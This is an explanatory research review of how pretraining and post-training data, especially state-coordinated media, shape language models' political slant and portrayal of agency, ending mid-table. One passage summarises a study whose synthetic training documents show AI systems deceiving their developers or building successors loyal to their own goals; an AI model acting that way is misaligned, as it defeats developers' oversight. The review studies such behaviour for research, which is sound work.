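Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with an article, often alongside unrelated material. Just 12 percent came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The state's standard phrases have evidently spread across the Chinese internet.

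Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in a typical corpus of this kind. That ratio compares state text copied anywhere with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13 percent of pages matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12. The difference is still large, but it concerns only the amount of state text. The study didn't measure whom that text shows acting.

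### Phrases that commercial models complete

To find out whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word sequences typical of it and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media sequences nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for the other sequences.

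To check whether slogans are simply easy to guess, the researchers looked up how each opening continues in a sample of the corpus. They found only one continuation for 44 percent of the ordinary openings, compared with 6 percent of the state ones. Many ordinary phrases were boilerplate, such as notices that a website doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models still completed at least as many of them.

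A model can memorise a phrase without learning who acts. One slogan that a model completed exactly invokes Xi's thought as a guide and then continues, in translation, "enhance the Four Consciousnesses", without mentioning who should enhance them.

### Three sets of training text

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its pretraining data. They continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, or general Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. They then gave each copy the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English.

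The researchers asked every copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had only the instruction training, and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o chose the answer from the copy with extra pretraining, so 50 percent means no change.

All three sets of text raised the win rate, and scripted news raised it most, to almost 80 percent after 6,400 examples. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", for example, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

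With scripted news alone, the result would have had several explanations. The model might have become more favourable because it had read more Chinese, or more newspapers, or more of what the government wrote. The three sets help to separate these:

| Comparison | Main difference in the training text |
|---|---|
| General web pages against no extra pretraining | More Chinese |
| Unscripted state news against general web pages | Articles from state-controlled newspapers |
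| Scripted against unscripted state news | Articles that follow a government script |

The last comparison is the most informative because the researchers also matched the two sets of news by topic, year and length. However, the topics were broad, such as "local politics", so the scripted and unscripted articles may still have covered different events. The unscripted articles also passed through state-controlled newsrooms, so the comparison shows only the effect of scripting, which is one part of state control.

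### Why 6,400 examples were enough

Llama 2 was originally trained on so little Chinese text that there were few other Chinese accounts of China to outweigh the new ones. The new text also came last in training, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. In commercial pretraining, state text would be mixed in with everything else. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority.

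The amount of text was still small. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples contained at most about 3.3 million tokens. The paper also calls these examples documents, but each set contained 41,517 articles and a full run used 64,000 examples, so examples and articles can't be quite the same thing.

The win rate also exaggerates small changes, because it measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. If extra pretraining made every answer slightly more favourable to China and the judge always noticed, the win rate would be 100 percent. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

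The main result held when the researchers adjusted fewer of the model's parameters and when they used Llama 3.1 8B instead. It was weaker when the instruction training was in Chinese. The published margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so the two versions in which the result held matter more than they might seem to.

### Spillover to related scripts

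The researchers asked the scripted-news model the same questions about China in other languages. Its answers changed most in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones.

Traditional Chinese is the same language written in a different set of characters, so a large effect is unsurprising. Japanese is a better test because it shares many characters with Chinese but has very different grammar. The result suggests that the model partly learned associations with particular tokens, rather than a view of China that would appear equally in any language. If commercial models learn in a similar way, state text should affect their Chinese answers more than their English ones.

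### Chinese and English answers compared

The fourth study tested that prediction. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects, each once in Chinese and once in English. Nine research assistants compared the two answers after translation into the same language, so they didn't know which had been prompted in Chinese. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for the other subjects.

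The second figure is an average across prompts that gave somewhat different results. Most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt for some of the other subjects and the answer to the English prompt for others.

With LLM judges and a similar set of questions, the share for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It was also higher for GPT-4o (84.0 percent) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6 percent). Several models also answered more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. These results are consistent with the influence of Chinese state media, though Chinese writers who have never seen a script may hold similar views.

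The fifth study used real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, in 47 percent and for information or an opinion in 30 percent. A model writing an essay on China's modernisation has to choose whom to present as carrying it out. Writing requests would therefore reveal more about how models assign agency than questions like "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?", where the user has already named the actor.

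### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese results, other countries with controlled media should show similar results. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers, so most text in the language probably comes from that country. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in both the national language and English.

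The lower a country's press freedom, the more favourable the answers in its national language were relative to those in English. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more favourable in English. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages generally didn't produce this pattern, so it isn't just that some languages lead to more favourable answers about every country.

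The effect of press freedom is hard to isolate, even with 37 countries. The least free group includes Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages have far less text online than Norwegian, and the freest group contains only Nordic and Baltic democracies.

The outcome also measures support for the government only approximately. About 18 of the 135 questions concerned opposition figures, because for most countries the questions about leaders covered two from the government and two from the opposition. The judge chose the answer that reflected better on the country, so praise for an opposition leader could count as favourable.

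### The same audits on newer models

The GPT and Claude models in the article date from 2024 or earlier, so the researchers reran the audits for the project's website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the national language in countries where the press is less free.

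The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. This affects some models much more than others. In the cross-national test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent.

Comparing a model's answers across languages misses a slant that is present in every language, much as swapping actors misses a lack of agency that both actors share. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59 percent of comparisons with its English answers, because the English answers were strongly favourable too. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares models with one another in the same language. In these comparisons, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

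Waight and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has trained a commercial model without state-influenced text and compared it with the original. This remains the main gap in the evidence, even with newer models. The scripted-news experiment shows that such text can change a small model, and the audits show that commercial models behave as expected if it had changed them too. Censorship could produce the same behavior by removing critical text, and so could a model's tendency to adapt to its likely reader. The researchers argue that no single study is decisive, but that state media control best explains all six results together.

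They also say that 1.64 percent is probably too low, because they could identify only some of the state-influenced text. In Good Authority, they add that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past.

### State media from 136 countries

China is an unusual case because so much Chinese text comes from other sources. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two large web corpora used for pretraining. They define state media broadly, so their dataset includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These are some of the languages with the highest shares:

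| Language | Share of all web pages that come from state media | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State-controlled outlets supply about 10 percent of all Uyghur pages (0.178 × 0.585). That figure includes outlets from every government that publishes in Uyghur, so the pages don't all present one state's account.

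For Chinese, the share is only 0.2 percent, compared with 1.64 percent in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while the CulturaX figure includes text copied to any site. Only 12 percent of those copies were on known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 is about 0.2. The close match is partly coincidence, since the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it shows how much copied text can be missed by counting only certain websites. The Uyghur share could be too low for the same reason.

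In English, controlled outlets accounted for 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of the total. Much of the recent change came from independent outlets, which Li and colleagues think are increasingly blocking web crawlers. They applied the 2025 labels to every year; with the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 percent.

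The dataset also contains statements that assign agency differently for the same event. One from Russian state media reads "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and one from Ukrainian state media reads "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Crimea is the actor in the Russian version and Russia is the actor in the Ukrainian one, so the version more favourable to Russia gives it less agency. Li and colleagues compared topics and claims about territory, but they didn't count how often each side appears as the actor.

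### State media in search results

State media can also reach an answer without being in the training data, because many chatbots use retrieval, where a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by having four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked 720 questions in the languages of the countries that claim the territories.

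In one version, the program searched only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, and in another it searched the state media of all the claimants. Answers differed most between languages when the program used only one country's state media, especially that country's English-language articles. For Llama 3.1 and Command-R, agreement with Wikipedia was then more than twice as high in the language of the country that controls the territory as in the other claimants' languages. The English articles may be more one-sided, or claims in English may influence models more, and the test can't separate these explanations.

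Searching all the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, the reference standard. Across both versions, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. All four models are from 2024. They chose an owner for each territory, so the results don't measure favourability or agency.

### Favourable answers in which nobody acts

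None of the six studies by Waight and colleagues measured agency either. Their judges chose the answer that reflected more positively on a country, leader or institution. The research assistants had no written definition of "more positively", so some may have credited a government for acting decisively, but nobody recorded how often this happened.

The supplement to the article prints the answers of the four Llama 2 models to a question about whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. They are short enough to rescore by hand:

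| Extra pretraining | Are the elections fair? | Is the government shown acting? |
|---|---|---|
| None | To a certain extent | No. The elections follow the rules, and someone monitors the results. |
| Scripted news | Yes | Yes. It oversees voters, punishes misconduct and works on reforms. |
| Unscripted state news | Yes, but many rules are unfair | Yes. It runs the system, may influence results and approves candidates. |
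| General web pages | Yes | No. The law protects voters, and someone announces the results. |

The answers that flatter the government are not always the ones that show it acting. The government acts in both answers from news-trained models, but only one of them is flattering. The web-trained model's answer is flattering even though the government does nothing in it. None of the four answers describes voters electing anyone.

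A program that scores only subjects and direct objects would probably miss the government in the unscripted-news answer, where it appears in phrases such as "implemented by the Chinese government" and "government approval". Coders would have to count these phrases too, preferably in the original Chinese, because translation can add or remove the passive voice.

Four answers to one question are too few to show a pattern, but it would be manageable to rescore all 576 final answers that the four models gave to the 144 questions about China. Two coders who read Chinese and don't know which model wrote each answer could list every actor in it and mark whether that actor decides, starts or controls something, only has something done to it, or neither. The key comparison would again be between scripted and unscripted news.

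Many of the questions, however, are poorly suited to showing which actors models treat as having agency. "Is China an autocracy?" can be answered with a description such as "China is an autocratic country", which includes no one's actions. A better test would be to ask the same models how a town recovered from a flood, or how a factory came to close, without specifying who was involved.

The original training ran on a single high-end graphics processor, so repeating it would take fairly little compute. Obtaining the text is harder because Waight and colleagues can't publish the full articles for copyright reasons. The dataset by Li and colleagues is open and includes about 419,000 Chinese state media pages in languages other than English, but it doesn't mark which ones follow a script.

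Researchers would also need to score how often the training articles show the government acting. If scripted articles do this more often than unscripted ones, and the model's stories change in the same direction, the wording of the articles becomes a plausible cause. If the articles don't differ, a more active government in the stories would need another explanation.

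## Changing the training data and separating the stages of training

A model's output can match its training text on who leads rescues simply because both reflect what really happens. Altering the text breaks its link to real events, because the researcher chooses who appears as the rescuer.

### Choices in the design

Training from scratch lets researchers control all of a model's training data, but each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models described below took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Continued pretraining, which the scripted-news experiment used, takes far less computing. However, the model has already been trained on millions of ordinary reports, and the new text may have an unusually strong effect because it comes last.

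Researchers also have to choose the dose, the share of the training text they change. A large dose is more likely to produce a visible effect, but real corpora may never contain that much one-sided text.

If researchers add 10,000 articles in which residents launch boats, the model also reads 10,000 more articles about floods, boats and small towns, any of which might change its stories. A control model should therefore read the same articles with officials launching the boats.

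Finally, researchers should test each model both before and after post-training, because the two tests can disagree even about the direction of an effect.

### Models that read about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models trained from scratch on different amounts and kinds of text about AI systems. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI, replacing 9.3 percent of the main corpus. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents, for example by deceiving its developers, and behaves well in the other's.

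The test had 4,174 questions, each with a well-behaved and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations, around 2,800 per question in each set. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option:

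| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The best-controlled comparison is between the last two rows, because those models were trained on similar numbers of synthetic documents about the same situations. The fall from 40 to 6 percent on questions without matching documents shows that the model didn't just memorise answers. But one language model wrote all the questions in the same format, so the trained model may have partly learned what a well-behaved option looks like.

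After identical post-training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

The model trained on text about misbehaving AI was the worst of the four as a base model, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that appears often in a model's earlier training data. Someone who tested only the finished assistants might conclude that training on stories about misbehaving AI improves models.

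Each version comes from a single training run, and the published margins of error cover only differences between prompts. Chance could explain the rise from 45 to 51 percent, but it is unlikely to explain the fall to 9 percent.

The actors in both sets of documents are AI systems, like the model itself. The test prompts tell the model that it is an AI assistant, so the experiment measures what it chooses in that role, not how it portrays governments or residents. The researchers changed which decisions the AI systems make in the documents but left their agency much the same, whereas in the flood reports the agency itself varies.

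### Early or late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of base training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. This changed the base models even more than spreading the documents throughout. After post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model that saw them only in a final round of continued pretraining. Developers who can't afford to train a model from scratch could therefore get similar results by adding the documents late.

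In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about timing. They added short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the training documents. In each comment, an assistant judges the preceding text by a written set of values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the last phase. The researchers matched the two models unusually closely. In the last phase, the second model was given the same documents again with the comments added, but only the comments counted towards its loss, so both models learned from exactly the same words.

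The early model followed the written values more closely and made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added text. The advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, but the larger models were also trained on five times as much text. Inserting the text late was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The benefits of the comments shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the assistant's voice in the comments.

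The two studies added different kinds of text and used different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if adding articles late in training didn't change how a model portrays residents, that would be only weak evidence that including the same articles throughout training would have no effect.

### Taking the passive away from a verb

In the closest experiment on grammar, *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) studied how a learner finds out that some verbs sound wrong in the passive. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although nobody teaches them this.

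The researchers trained models with 117 million parameters on 100 million words of web text. In the original corpus, "drop" appeared in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones, while "last" appeared in 723 active sentences with an object and 4 passive ones. The researchers deleted passives of "drop" until the ratio matched that of "last", which left 3,253 active sentences and 18 passive ones. They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered corpus, using different random seeds.

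To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of sentence pairs such as "A boy dropped the cup" and "The cup was dropped by a boy":

passive drop = log p(active sentence) − log p(passive sentence)

The deletions raised this difference by 2 to 4 for the altered verbs. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the passive became 7 to 55 times less likely relative to the active. Other verbs showed no significant change. For "drop", the researchers had removed only about 1,150 sentences, so a very small change to a corpus can have a clear and specific effect.

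Frequency explained only part of the difference, since the models still accepted most of the altered verbs in the passive more readily than "last". In another version of the experiment, Leong and Linzen left the passive sentences unchanged and put verbs like "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences that had contained verbs like "drop". This made the models somewhat more likely to accept "cost" and "resemble" in the passive, but it had no consistent effect on "last".

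They also added an invented verb that appeared only in active sentences, in up to 2,000 places. The more often it appeared, the less the models accepted it in the passive. Sentences that didn't receive the invented verb stayed in the corpus with their original verbs, so the corpus was the same size however often the invented verb appeared.

These experiments show that training data has a causal effect on the acceptability of sentences, but they did not test its effect on agency. The test passives always named the doer ("by a boy"), and the researchers altered the verbs but not the actors. Training data that nearly always describes a police force's shootings in the passive might similarly affect a model's sentences about that force, but results about "drop" can't show whether it does.

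### Exchanging the later training

A way to find out where a skew comes from that takes less compute is to keep the pretrained models and swap the data used to finetune them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained each of two base models (OLMo-7B and T5-11B) on each of two collections of example instructions and answers (Tulu-2 and Flan), three times per combination.

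The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In the anchoring test, a model plays a manager who chooses what share of a budget to allocate. In one version, they first ask the model whether the share should be above 74 percent. If that number raises the model's answer, the model shows the bias.

To find out whether the base model or the instruction data had more influence on the biases, the researchers tested whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base model or when they shared instruction data. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and around 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The base model mattered more, although even that grouping was loose. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained showed the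 same pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data between OLMo and T5, so they can conclude that the swap had a small effect. They have less basis for attributing the remaining differences to the pretraining text, because the two models also differ in architecture and size, and the study didn't change either model's pretraining data. The study measured irrational judgements rather than agency.

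A base model can look neutral on a test and still determine which way later training pushes it, which matters for every comparison of base models with assistants. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each model's usual instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models still moved in the direction typical of their base.

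### Models that match their corpora

Two other studies compared models with their training data without altering it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. OLMo 3's post-training data had 4.5 to 6.3, although less of that text was political.

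The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' own positions on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, though usually more weakly, so post-training probably did not create those leanings.

The correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence that the models learned their positions from these corpora. The pretraining corpora correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues call the link associative rather than causal. They measured political positions rather than agency, and a model's output can favour generous welfare while portraying the people who receive it as passive.

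Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced the association between gender and occupation from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, to the first OLMo models. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. They then collected over 3 million answers to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...".

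In the Dolma corpus, the average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split between men and women. The base model exaggerated this skew to 35 points. The version that had also received preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, was again 25 points away on average, but it now over-represented women in most occupations, which a measure of distance alone would not show.

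The reversal doesn't directly reflect the later training data either, since 61 percent of the gendered associations in the instruction data were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data contributed, because its rejected answers were more skewed towards men than its accepted ones, and training pushes a model away from rejected answers.

The study didn't retrain a model to check this. It gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the assistants questions, and this difference may account for part of the change. The real labour market could explain why construction is associated with men in both Dolma and OLMo. The study measured who appears in a job, not whether they are treated as having agency.

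### What developers add later

OLMo's reversal shows how much can change after pretraining, and the country swaps by Bladon and Bent also suggest that post-training matters. In six of their seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from the developer's home country. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also counts the size of each shift gives p = 0.032.

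Only Alibaba's Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Instructing it to answer neutrally reduced this preference by 36 to 56 percent, depending on the question. Letting it write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing reduced the preference from about 18:1 to about 2:1. Bladon and Bent can't tell which step of post-training was responsible, or whether anyone intended the result. Training a model to be polite or cautious might change its answers about countries as a side effect.

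These later steps may affect newer models even more. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training moved models away from human behaviour in every area tested, and that the gap was wider in recent generations. The gaps were largest for reasoning and for tasks from the psychology of language, the area closest to the experiments on "shot" and "died".

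The stages of training are also not fully separate. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Qwen 2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, so its base model may have absorbed some of an earlier model's post-training. Pretraining can also influence post-training through reward models, programs that score answers and that developers often use to guide post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten open reward models and found that their values depend partly on the pretrained models they were built from. A preference that first appears after post-training may therefore come from a pretraining corpus, possibly another model's.

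Which stage matters most may depend on the kind of skew. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo 3 through every stage with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the model after instruction training always said "Monarch", and it still did so in 93 percent of everyday scenarios, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. Asked for a random number, it said "42" in 73 percent of answers, but in only 13 percent of the scenarios. The table shows how many requests produced each kind of fixed answer:

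| Stage of OLMo 3 | Fixed answer that survives rewording | Fixed answer that depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many fixed answers, but most of them change when the request is reworded. The most persistent answers matched the base model's most common answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the least persistent. Vo and colleagues measured repeated choices rather than agency, and they didn't alter the pretraining text, but their method would still suit the flood stories. If the army leads the rescue across 30 differently worded requests, pretraining is the first place to look for the cause. If it leads the rescue under only one wording, post-training is the more likely source.

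### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to have compared how models portray actors when some are trained on accounts that name the doer and others on accounts of the same events that leave the doer out. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented to show the calculation.

Researchers write 40,000 short news articles about two fictional agencies that run dams in neighbouring regions, half about the Orlen Water Board and half about the Tavik Water Board. In half of the events the board does harm, for example by opening the gates and flooding farms, and in the other half it helps, for example by sending boats. With both kinds of event, researchers can test whether leaving out the doer reduces the agency the model attributes to a board in general or only shields the board from blame.

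The articles come in five versions:

| Version | Sentences about Orlen | Sentences about Tavik |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | The Orlen Water Board opened the gates. | The Tavik Water Board opened the gates. |
| Orlen omitted | The gates were opened. | The Tavik Water Board opened the gates. |
| Tavik omitted | The Orlen Water Board opened the gates. | The gates were opened. |
| Orlen passive | The gates were opened by the Orlen Water Board. | The Tavik Water Board opened the gates. |
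| Tavik passive | The Orlen Water Board opened the gates. | The gates were opened by the Tavik Water Board. |

Leaving out the doer would normally also remove a fact and a mention of the agency's name. Every version of each article therefore ends with the same line ("Gate operator: Orlen Water Board"), and the versions that omit the doer mention the agency neutrally elsewhere, so that its name appears equally often in all versions.

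The articles average 250 tokens each and contain 10 million tokens in total, or 1 percent of a continued-pretraining run of 1 billion tokens. The other 99 percent is ordinary text, identical and in the same order in every run. To test smaller doses, researchers could omit the doer in only 10 or 50 percent of one agency's articles and leave the rest in the active voice. This keeps the corpus the same size, as in Leong and Linzen's experiment with the invented verb.

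Running each of the five versions five times makes 25 runs. For an open model with 7 billion parameters, each run would take roughly 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about 750 hours in total. That is less than 4 percent of the processor time Tice and colleagues needed for a single model. Early and late text may have different effects, so researchers should repeat the main versions with a smaller model trained from scratch.

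They would test every model before and after the same post-training. In the main test, an actor swap, one prompt describes a flood in a district served by one of the agencies, without saying who did what, and asks for an account of the night. A second prompt changes only the agency's name. Coders who don't know which prompt the model received then mark whether its account has the agency deciding, starting or controlling anything. The agencies are fictional and have no known capabilities, so models should not reject the premise for one agency but accept it for the other, a problem that complicated the country swaps.

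Suppose the agencies act in these shares of the stories:

| Training text | Orlen acts | Tavik acts | Tavik's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlen omitted | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Tavik omitted | 52% | 43% | −9 points |

The effect of leaving out the doer is half the difference between the two leads, (15 − (−9)) / 2 = 12 points. The average of the leads, (15 − 9) / 2 = 3 points, is a preference for Tavik that doesn't depend on which agency the articles omitted, perhaps caused by how the name sounds. Training only the first model would have given an estimate of 15 points, which wrongly includes this preference in the effect of the text.

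The passive versions show whether word order matters when the articles still name the doer. The change in word order made no significant difference when people judged police killings. Researchers would separately ask the models who operated the gates, to check that they still know the fact, and how responsible the agency was. A model has learned only the wording if it writes more passives but the coders see no less agency in its text.

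The prompts should include both active and passive sentences, because models may not carry over what they learn from one form to the other. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who had encountered an invented verb only in active sentences readily accepted it in the passive, while the models did not. But *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) found that BERT, an older kind of model, could correctly place newly taught nouns in passive sentences after seeing them only in active ones.

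Base models often write rambling stories, so a second measure would help. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the probabilities a medical language model gave to words such as "requested", "agreed" and "declined" for different patients in identical clinical sentences. Words for both cooperation and resistance were less probable for Black patients. The audit measured something very close to agency, but it didn't alter the training text. Making the same comparison for the two water boards would need no coders and could track the effect throughout training.

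An effect on fictional agencies might not carry over to real ones, because a model has already read a great deal about real agencies. The next step would be to rewrite real reports of police shootings in the same five ways, with civilian shootings in place of the second agency. If the effect shrinks from 12 points to 1, the wording of news reports can still shape how a model portrays an unfamiliar actor, but changing how it portrays the police would take far more than 40,000 articles.

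## Reducing a skew in who is shown as acting

If a model keeps leaving officers out of its accounts of police shootings, its developer can change the training text or train the finished model further. A user can change the prompt or edit the answer. Researchers have tried all four methods against political slant, stereotypes and loaded wording, but rarely against a skew in who is shown as acting.

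### Removing text before training

Developers already filter training data for quality, but Ceron and colleagues found that the usual filtering has little effect on political content. So a filter probably has to target a skew to reduce it.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a filter of that kind. They trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 34 European languages. In every language, they removed blacklisted websites, including Russian state outlets that the EU has banned. The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

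Bergmanis and colleagues give Russian law as their main reason. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and the state suppresses dissent from its position on LGBT rights. Russian web pages on these topics tend to give one view because the others are illegal. They also cite a pro-Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach readers.

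A topic filter is an imprecise way to change who is shown as acting, because it sorts documents by subject. An article that blames Ukraine for the war and one by an exiled Russian journalist who blames the Kremlin could easily fall in the same cluster and both be removed. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They ran no bias tests, and training comparison versions would have taken too much computing, since the model took about 1.5 million processor hours. It is therefore unknown whether the filter changed the model's answers or whom it portrays as acting. Comparing two small models, one trained with the deleted 5 percent and one without, would give a first indication.

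Adding text may work better than removing it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about well-behaved AI improved the model's choices more than removing most text about AI did. For floods, this would mean adding accurate reports of rescues by residents.

### Rewarding balanced answers

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, work on the finished model instead. They want it to treat matching left-wing and right-wing topics alike, and they list 38 techniques that can make an answer slanted while it appears neutral. One of the seven categories is "agency and causality", which includes these three:

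| Technique | Example | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | "Mistakes were made" instead of "The CEO made mistakes" | The actor left out |
| Nominalisation | "The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it" | The actor whose responsibility becomes abstract |
| Assignment of causes | An opponent fails through personal flaws and succeeds through luck, and an ally the reverse | The side that gets credit for success and excuses for failure |

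The list treats agency mainly as grounds for blame, which suits a bombing but not a rescue. "Eleven people were brought to safety" also leaves out who acted, but in this case the rescuers lose credit.

To turn the list into a training signal, Phan and colleagues took about 500 disputed topics and wrote a prompt for each, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every prompt twice, once with a hidden left-wing slant and once with a hidden right-wing one. The model in training, Qwen3-14B, then answered the same prompts. An LLM judge used the list to place each answer on a scale between the two slanted ones and also rated its substance. The reward is the product of the points for balance and substance:

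| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, reaches a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
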